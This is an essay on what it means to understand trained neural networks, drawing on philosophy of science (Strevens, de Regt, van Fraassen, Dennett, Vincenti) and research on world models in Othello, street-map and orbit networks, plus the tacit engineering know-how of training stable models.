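Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends the "simple view" that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. A person might learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion without seeing how the derivation works. Strevens would say this person does not understand Kepler's laws. He also thinks the explanation has to be correct. Young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, may follow every step of their explanation, but they don't understand the canyon because the explanation is false.

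This standard is demanding for a trained network. The explanation would have to be true of the computation the network performs, not merely fit its outputs. The researcher would also have to be able to follow the explanation, so trusting a colleague's correct analysis would not be enough.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks emphasise skill instead. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), they argue that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt's criterion, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, is that scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed box will raise the pressure, because the molecules hit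 the walls harder. A researcher who understood the readmission network this way could say, without running it, roughly how its estimates would shift if hospitals began to record more diagnoses. Her ability to do this would depend partly on her training.

In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt describes understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use an intelligible theory to predict it. He does not require the theory to be true. Strevens would distinguish understanding a theory from understanding the phenomenon it describes. Historians understand the phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning, because they can use it to construct the explanations it offers, but the chemists who believed it did not understand burning. Likewise, a researcher could learn to use a mathematical theory of neural networks with ease without understanding the networks people train, if the theory is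 false of them.

Catherine Elgin gives a different reason for relaxing the demand for truth, which is that scientists learn a great deal from models that are false if read literally. One model of gases assumes that distant molecules exert no force on each other. Strevens replies that this model is true when properly interpreted, as meaning that these forces make no difference to the approximate law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. The disagreement affects what would count as a good simplification of a network. Suppose a researcher describes the readmission network as if most of its weights were zero. Elgin could accept this as a falsehood that gives real understanding, but Strevens would accept it only if the ignored weights made no difference to the behaviour the researcher wanted to explain.

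Peter Lipton argued that understanding does not always need an explanation. In one of his examples, a person plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but cannot put it into words. By this standard, someone might understand a network after long experience of changing its inputs and watching the results, even if she could not say what she had learned. Strevens would say that she might grasp an explanation she cannot express, so he and Lipton might agree that she understands.

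Lipton and Strevens disagree more sharply about a fixed boxing match. Malloy, much the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thinks a spectator who knows only about the fix understands why Wilson won. Strevens thinks the spectator has the wrong explanation. Strevens seems right, although the spectator does know an important fact, that Wilson would have won even without the lucky punch.

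### A perfect predictor with a lookup table

The barometer and flagpole examples show that someone can predict one thing well and still be wrong about others. A person who thinks barometers cause storms will forecast the weather correctly, but will also expect to prevent a storm by holding up the needle. So perhaps prediction falls short only when it covers too few cases. Someone who could predict every outcome under every possible intervention, including changes to a system's internal parts, would know that raising the pole lengthens the shadow and that lowering the lamp doesn't change the pole's height. It is hard to name any fact about what depends on what that this person wouldn't know.

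Suppose someone gets all her answers from a lookup table with one row for each possible situation. For addition on a clock face, the table needs only 12 × 12 = 144 rows. For the readmission network, even if each of its 1,667 inputs were a simple yes or no, the table would need 2¹⁶⁶⁷ rows, or about 10⁵⁰². Nobody could build that table, but the small one shows that she can correctly answer that 9 plus 5 makes 2 without knowing what addition is. On a clock with 13 hours, 9 plus 5 makes 1, so her table gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows the rule can add the numbers and subtract 13 if the total is larger than 13. The rule replaces all 144 rows and also works on clocks with a different number of hours.

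A defender of prediction can fairly reply that a complete table would include the 13-hour clock, so transfer cannot be what such a table lacks. But its owner would still struggle with questions about many rows at once, such as whether any patient's estimated risk falls when we add an earlier hospital visit. The table contains the answer, but finding it would require comparing too many rows to be practical. Someone who knows that the model adds up separate contributions, and that the contribution from earlier visits only rises, can answer at once.

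Hempel recounts a historical case from Galileo's work on projectiles. Gunners already knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest at an elevation of 45°. Galileo derived this from general laws, and one of his characters remarks that "to understand why this happens far outweighs the mere information". In modern notation, if we ignore air resistance, the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed of the shot, θ the elevation and g the acceleration due to gravity. The sine is largest when 2θ is 90°, which gives the gunners' 45°. It also has the same value for 2θ = 80° and 2θ = 100°, so shots at 40° and 50° should land equally far away. Galileo thought that perhaps nobody had ever observed this. His theory gave him new cases that the gunners' experience had not. But real cannonballs do meet air resistance, so a good table of test shots could still be more accurate for a particular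 gun.

Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, as Woodward points out. If we know that an animal is a polar bear, we can infer that it is white and has a heart, but we learn little about why it has these traits. Statisticians can also summarise the correlations between ten intelligence tests with ten numbers, each measuring how strongly one test is related to a single common factor. These numbers yield all 45 correlations between pairs of tests, but they don't show that the factor causes anything. A short description provides understanding only if it describes what would change under interventions.

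The lookup table has a real counterpart in trained networks. A copy of the readmission network predicts the original's outputs perfectly, even after the same change is made to the weights of both, but the copy's owner may still be unable to answer questions about more cases than she has time to run. The difference between prediction and understanding is therefore partly one of degree. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range and precision of a person's predictions as a rough but incomplete measure of understanding, because science also requires people to make their knowledge explicit.

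### The feeling of understanding

People often judge whether they understand something by whether it makes sense to them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how reliable this judgment is in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then explained in writing, step by step, how some of these devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after they tried to answer a question about the mechanism.

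Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker when they asked about facts, procedures or the plots of films, so it was not just overconfidence. It was strongest for devices with visible parts, perhaps because people mistake what they can see while looking at a device for what they know about it. The participants were judging household objects, not their own research, but the experiment suggests that someone who feels she understands a mechanism should try to write down how it works.

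Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists have the same problem. Many bad explanations have felt right, just as good ones do. Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe, and thought it pointless to look for other reasons why heavy things fall towards it. Trout traces much of the feeling to two well-known biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of them showed the bias, typically remembering higher probabilities than they had actually given for things they believed had happened. Explanations also usually come after the event, when the outcome can easily seem inevitable.

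The other bias is overconfidence. In a study of judgments about causes of death, when people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence among physicists and economists judging questions in their own fields.

These studies measured confidence in facts and forecasts, and Trout assumes that people judge explanations in the same way. Rozenblit and Keil's results make that assumption more plausible. Trout worries that people stop looking for an explanation once they have the feeling of understanding, whether or not the one they have found is true. He does not claim that the feeling is always wrong, since Copernicus was very confident too.

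## Does a model that predicts well describe something real?

Copernicus believed that the earth really moves. Andreas Osiander, the theologian who oversaw the printing of his book in 1543, added an unsigned preface advising readers not to take the idea literally. He wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with the observations. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism. Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for prediction, which need not describe anything beyond what people observe. Scientific realists think a theory's predictive success is a reason to believe it is at least roughly true, including its claims about things nobody can see.

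The same disagreement arises over trained networks. A network that predicts well may have captured part of the process that produced its data, or it may have picked up correlations that happen to give good predictions. For small networks, researchers can use experiments to partly determine which is true.

### The miracle argument and its critics

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for realism in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be an astonishing coincidence that so many predictions based on electrons come true.

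In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen agreed with realists that a theory of electrons makes claims that are literally true or false, but thought that a scientist can accept the theory without believing all of them. In his view, which he called constructive empiricism, science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable. He didn't consider the success of today's theories miraculous. He thought they succeed because scientists dropped the ones that failed, just as mice run from cats because the mice that didn't run died.

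This reply fits neural networks almost literally. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, so a low training loss can be explained without assuming that the network describes anything real. But while selection explains why we have a successful network, it doesn't explain why that network succeeds on cases that played no part in its selection. Realists have usually given most weight to surprising new predictions. When Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave, Siméon Poisson calculated that a round obstacle's shadow should then have a bright spot in the middle. Poisson thought this absurd, but the spot appeared in an experiment. A prediction about a held-out patient is new in a much weaker sense, because the patient comes from the same hospital as the training patients.

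The argument also depends on how many wrong models would predict well. Suppose one candidate in a hundred captures the real structure and always predicts well, while 5% of the others also predict well. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones would predict well, so a model that does has only a 17% chance of being right. In *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, Sprenger (2015) concludes from a more careful analysis that the argument's force varies between disciplines, depending on how stable their theories are. The argument looks weak in machine learning, because Rashomon sets show that many different models can pass the same test.

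*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* defends a version of Putnam's no miracles argument for systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its conclusion is that if Putnam's argument is sound for scientific theories, a similar one is sound for AI systems, and the best explanation of their success is that they accurately represent important aspects of the world. Someone who rejects Putnam's argument can still accept this conditional conclusion.

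In 1981 Larry Laudan challenged the original argument by listing theories that had succeeded in their day but that scientists later rejected, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Laplace used the caloric theory to calculate the speed of sound and got closer to the measured value than Newton had. Laudan argued that if false theories succeeded so often in the past, a theory's success now is poor evidence that it is true.

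Laudan could list successful theories that turned out to be false because those theories were written down, so later scientists could see what was wrong with them. Engineers constantly discard neural networks, but usually because a newer one is more accurate, and nobody finds out whether the old one described the world correctly.

In 1989, John Worrall proposed a compromise called structural realism. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, which doesn't exist, yet his equations for how much light glass reflects remain part of modern physics. Worrall concluded that we should trust successful theories about how things are related, but not about what the things are. This position is appealing for neural networks because a network's internal states might be related to each other as the squares of a chessboard are, even if nothing inside it resembles a board.

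In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for structural realism in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. Given enough objects, one can define relations among them that have any structure. A network contains many numbers, so a researcher who looks hard enough may find a map or a board in them that the network never uses. Evidence that a network has captured a structure should therefore include evidence that its predictions depend on that structure.

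### Is opacity the obstacle?

Even if a network has captured something real, people may not be able to learn about the world from it. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity, which is the usual explanation.

Sullivan's example of an ordinary model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After several rounds, the board is segregated, even though a coin stays put when just 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The simulation shows how mild preferences could produce segregation. Showing that they do required evidence that such preferences affect where people move,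 which researchers gathered only years later and which is still limited. Nobody needed to know how a computer carried out the simulation, or even whether one was used. Sullivan thinks the same can hold for neural networks. One of her cases is Deep Patient, a network that uses medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia more accurately than competing models.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding and fails if understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon. Beisbart later examined the conditions under which networks could provide explanatory understanding in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, doubts the comparison with toy models like Schelling's and treats networks as phenomenological models, which capture how something behaves without giving the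 mechanism behind it.

Sullivan is right that nobody needs every detail of a model, but opacity matters, if only because it makes the link between a model and the real world harder to test. Anyone can read Schelling's rule and then check whether real families follow it. To gather the same kind of evidence for a network, a researcher first has to find out which dependencies the network has learned. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data because one system had printed it as a rule.

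### A board inside a game-playing network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move's legality can therefore depend on discs far across the board. The researchers trained the network only on lists of moves, such as "E3", from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising the training games can't explain this, because a network trained with one of the four possible opening moves excluded still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

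Li and colleagues looked for a board using probes, which are small separate models trained to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Their best probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. They then altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

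Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of how the network represents the board. Probes that could only take weighted sums of the network's activity were bad at classifying a disc as black or white, but up to 99.6% accurate at classifying whether it belonged to the player about to move. Adding a fixed list of numbers to that activity was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation.

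These experiments answer Newman's objection for this network, since the predictions change with the board. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. It probably also has shortcuts for nearly full boards that don't require the complete board.

Some researchers worried that the probes were computing part of the board themselves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and compared the models' internal states directly with each other. The states matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence that the models learned the board. But the models were much worse at looking ahead. With the most training data, they made an illegal move less than 0.1% of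 the time when predicting one move, and 3 to 6% of the time when predicting two in a row.

### A street map that looked incoherent

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued that producing legal next moves is too easy a test. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

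Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They trained networks on lists of turns between a starting point and a destination. One set of training routes followed the shortest paths, and another wandered at random. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

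A harder test compares two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any directions that are possible after one must be possible after the other. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50. The map that best fitted the random-walk network's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Detours also reduced the number of valid routes. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-path network's valid routes from 99% to 69%, although 74% of the random-walk network's routes were still valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

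Later work suggests that the problem was smaller than the tests indicated. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports much better results from networks with more layers, and changes the test so that it no longer requires longer-range planning than the training routes did. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect it from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position, the network usually gave the correct turn for the new location.

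The network's mistakes came from errors in how it tracked its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a much smaller space, so a weak signal for one intersection can activate another. This happened mostly on trips far longer than those it had trained on. In the two-route test, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network represented the correct final intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

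That is a convincing defence of the random-walk network, but not of the one trained on shortest paths, for which only 13% of intersections met the same standard. This second network had looked the most impressive as a route planner despite its poor map, so success at the task was a bad guide to which network had captured the streets.

### Orbits without gravity

Gravity is closer than Manhattan's streets to what realists and van Fraassen disagree about, because streets are visible and nobody can observe a force directly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict where the planets would go next. On new systems, the network's R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9999.

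They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor, so they searched for the formula that best described those predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and each of the other four samples gave a different formula. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

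In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for force rose to 0.999.

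A standard approximation shows why two positions favour forces:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Given two positions, the network only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. By restricting the network to two positions, the researchers supplied some of the physics themselves. When it had a long history, the network found ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had before Newton, and predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

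The ellipses are real, so this network had captured something true about its data. Van Fraassen might ask for no more, since the planets' positions are what people observe. But an ellipse doesn't help predict how an apple falls or how a new planet would pull on the others. Training for accuracy selected the structure that was most useful for the training task, and Newton's law would have been more useful only on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained an Othello network further to draw the board. It often drew one with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

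### Do capable models converge?

If different networks trained on different data came to represent the world in the same way, that would be some evidence that their representations capture something real. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. As image models and text models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The researchers suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and they named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

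The evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing neighbours. The test finds the ten items closest to a photograph in an image model and the ten closest to its caption in a language model, then counts how many are the same. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that this is a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims. Two models can place the same items closest to each other and still arrange the whole collection differently.

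Large networks can also look alike by chance, because they offer so many ways to match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retests the claim with a correction for this. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, agreement about which inputs are neighbours still grows with model size after the correction, but most of the growth in a measure of overall similarity disappears. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

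Even if models agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong, as astronomers were when they agreed for centuries that the sun goes round the earth. People take the photographs and write the captions that models learn from, so the models may agree because they learned the same human habits of noticing and describing.

### When a model "believes" or "wants"

Realism is also an issue for descriptions of the network itself. People say that a chatbot believes Paris is in France or wants to please its user, and it isn't obvious whether such sentences state facts.

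The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can calculate from its physics, or assume that it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. The third way, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits, but can safely expect it to take an undefended queen. The intentional stance is tempting for trained networks because their physics is too complicated to calculate from and no designer chose their weights.

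Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it literally has beliefs. Critics called this instrumentalism. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he answered that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. Suppose 900 dots form black and white stripes, and 1% of them are flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but someone who mentions the stripes needs only about 73 more bits to record the exceptions. With 25% of the dots flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the stripes are still real but less useful. At 50%, mentioning the stripes saves nothing. Dennett thought beliefs were patterns of this kind in behaviour, so they can be real even though predictions based on them sometimes fail.

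Other philosophers required more. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that a belief is an internal state that represents something and causes behaviour. The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same system, because a giant lookup table might behave exactly like a believer without having any such state.

The statement that the Othello network "believes that this square is black" predicts the network's moves and comes close to describing something real inside it. Researchers have found the corresponding internal state and changed the moves by changing it. The statement is less accurate late in the game, when the network may choose a move before it has worked out the board.

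When the taxi network makes an illegal turn, an observer could say that it believes in a street that doesn't exist, or that it knows the streets but has lost track of its position. Both descriptions fit the turn, but only the second predicts that strengthening the network's record of its position would reduce illegal turns. Strengthening it did reduce them, so the second description is closer to the truth. Describing a network as having beliefs is more than a convenience when the description correctly predicts the results of such interventions.

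The claim that the taxi network "wants" to reach its destination can be tested in the same way. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network has an internal compass that points towards the destination. When they fixed the compass to north, the taxi drove north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. So something in the network corresponds to wanting to arrive. But the taxi's route is much less direct than "it wants to get there" would suggest if taken at face value. It wanders and often overshoots its goal, because the random routes the network learned from did too.

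Often the only evidence that a large language model wants something is its output, and its statements about itself are a poor guide. Assuming that it has a particular want may still predict what it will do in familiar situations, but that success alone does not show that the same want will guide it in new ones.

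## What do people who train neural networks know?

Engineers routinely train networks that neither they nor anyone else can explain. They choose a design, prepare the data, notice when training goes wrong and usually fix it. Less experienced people who follow what look like the same steps often get much worse results, so experienced engineers must know something the others don't. This knowledge may be a skill, a set of facts about what works, or some understanding of why it works.

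### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. A person can tell good jokes without being able to state any rules for making them. Ryle's main argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required thinking of the right rule first, then thinking of that rule intelligently would require thinking of another rule, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that people must be able to act intelligently without always thinking of a rule first.

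Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle does know a fact, that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one, but she knows it in a practical way that she couldn't get from a book. Whether or not they are right, engineers can write down much of what they know about training as recipes, which are steps that usually produce a working network. A recipe states a fact about what works but doesn't explain why it works.

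Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot write down. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the side they are falling to. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar skill. Karpathy, a computer scientist, likes to watch how a network's predictions on a few fixed examples change during training, and writes that one can often "feel" the network struggling if the predictions wiggle too much.

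Some knowledge is missing from the literature only because nobody has written it down. According to Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, papers gloss over the process that led to their results to tell a cleaner story, and engineers in industry rarely have time to write about theirs. Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that laboratories could not build a new kind of laser from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A good playbook can pass on the recipes that papers leave out, but probably less of the feel that Karpathy describes.

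### What Vincenti found in aircraft design

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti studied how his own field gained its knowledge. One of his cases is the aircraft propeller. No theory was accurate enough to design with, so from 1916 two engineers at Stanford tested dozens of model propellers in a wind tunnel, varying their shape systematically. Their tables helped designers choose a propeller but did not explain its performance. Vincenti argued that engineering knowledge is more than applied science, because engineers produce much of it themselves by their own methods.

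He sorted engineering knowledge into six kinds, all of which have counterparts in training networks. Engineers start from a basic design that everyone takes for granted. For most language models, this is the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Engineers also need specifications. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model that has only 3 billion parameters because it is meant to run on phones.

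Engineers use theoretical tools too. Karpathy advises checking the loss before training begins. An untrained network choosing among ten labels should give each a probability of 1/10, so the usual loss for such tasks should start at −ln(1/10), or about 2.3. A very different value is a sign of a mistake in the setup. Engineers get their measured data mostly from small training runs, much as the propeller data came from small models.

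The other two kinds are practical lessons and procedures for reaching a design. One lesson from Hugging Face is that training on scientific papers can make a small language model worse, although they seem like excellent material. Its main procedure is to change one thing at a time and keep a change only if tests show that it helps.

Vincenti also describes a wing that Consolidated Aircraft adopted for its B-24 bomber after the shape had done remarkably well in a wind tunnel, although nobody could explain the result. A close parallel is Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Every layer of a transformer contains a small network that multiplies its input x by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a second table:

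max(xW₁, 0)W₂

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tried several replacements, including one called SwiGLU:

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Swish is a smooth function, and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so the numbers in one list act as gates that strengthen or weaken those in the other. Shazeer made the layer narrower to compensate for the extra table of weights. The loss on held-out text fell from 1.677 to 1.636. In shorter runs that he repeated four times, the gap was about 0.05 and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.01, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers did better, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

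### Diagnosing an unstable training run

If a network's loss falls steadily for 10,000 steps and then shoots up, an engineer will usually suspect the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. A network with a single weight w shows why. If the loss is 5w², its slope is 10w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.15 this factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots zero but ends up half as far from it as before. With η = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, so each step leaves the weight further from zero and more than doubles the loss.

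A real network has too many weights for such a simple calculation, and their slopes keep changing, so engineers look for the limit by experiment. In the procedure Google recommends, the engineer first trains the network at many learning rates and notes the best one. She then looks at the loss curves for slightly higher rates. If the loss goes up for a while at those rates, instability is probably limiting the network's performance, and fixing it should improve the result. She also records the size of the gradient, the list of all the slopes, because a few unusually large gradients can cause a sudden jump. Some instability comes so early that ordinary checks miss it, so she may run 500 steps at twice the best rate and measure the loss after each one.

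A common remedy for instability early in training is warmup, which means raising the learning rate gradually from zero. In one of Google's examples, a small design change had made an image network unstable at high learning rates, and 1,000 steps of warmup fixed the instability. Some networks need only 100 steps and others more than 40,000. The advice is to try several lengths and keep the shortest that works.

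If the problem is an occasional huge gradient, the engineer can clip it:

g′ = λg / |g| whenever |g| > λ

Here g is the gradient, |g| its size and λ a limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 20 shrinks to size 1 but keeps its direction. Google suggests a limit that about one gradient in ten exceeds. If more than half exceed it, the engineer is in effect lowering the learning rate, and might as well do that directly. She can also try another optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Lowering the learning rate is the last option on the list.

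People who train neural networks can easily see why clipping limits the damage from one bad step, but they choose the warmup length and clipping limit by trial and error. Tang and colleagues (2023) wrote that people whose training is unstable rely on "empirical solutions and sometimes on luck" and could act more confidently if they knew the cause.

Many faults cause no spike. Karpathy gives the example of someone who mirrors training images to get more data but forgets to change the labels to match. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. To catch such faults, he runs tests whose correct outcome he knows in advance. For example, a correctly built network should be able to memorise two examples perfectly, and should do worse when all its inputs are set to zero.

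Testing everything takes a lot of computing time. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one component to measure its effect. Ablations and debugging used 161,280 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The engineers still had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens (pieces of text) because of an unexpected problem with scaling up.

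In Woodward's sense, these engineers understand something about training. They know how the loss would change if they raised the learning rate or clipped the gradients, because they and others have tried both. They know much less about the mechanism, or about how far these relations hold for larger networks and other data.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he argued that machine learning had become alchemy. Rahimi granted that alchemists had improved metallurgy, dyes and glass. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and later scientists had to discard much of their theory.

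Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on reliable, verifiable knowledge. To show how fragile the methods were, he read out an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had gone from under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how some software rounded numbers. The cause was far from obvious. Rahimi asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why methods work.

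Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He said criticising engineers for this was like criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines decades later. LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite evidence that they worked, partly because they preferred methods with mathematical guarantees. He compared this preference to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

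Both men wanted better theory. LeCun has the stronger argument about history, and the success of neural networks since 2017 supports him. But his examples show only that people can build useful things before they understand them. They don't resolve Rahimi's worry that a recipe may fail after a change that nobody thought important. Researchers can measure how often that happens.

### How well recipes transfer

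Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt a wide range of published improvements to the transformer and compared them under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully help. Those that did were mainly small changes, changes that made the network larger or slower, or changes first developed in the codebase the researchers used for their tests. Programming mistakes are unlikely to explain all the failures, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The researchers suspect that a method's success often depends on details of the surrounding software.

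They kept the learning rate and similar settings fixed because they wanted to find improvements that work regardless of such settings. This may be unfair to methods that need different settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, show how much settings matter. Most language models are trained with an optimiser called AdamW, and papers proposing replacements typically claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double the speed of AdamW on a small model. Many of the claimed gains had come from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned old one, as Efron had warned in his reply to Breiman.

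Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers equally. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were about 1.1 times as fast, so they needed roughly 91% as much text to reach the same loss. Comparing optimisers partway through training could also mislead, because their loss curves sometimes crossed several times before the end.

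Even careful comparisons can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon beat another, Mars, while a different group found the opposite at about the same time. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the other group's much smaller batches of text, which suited Mars better. Both results may be right for the conditions tested, but someone who reads only the rankings would not know which to follow. If she had a theory of why each optimiser works, she might at least know that batch size matters.

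Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts a small model will almost certainly hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model needs further tests.

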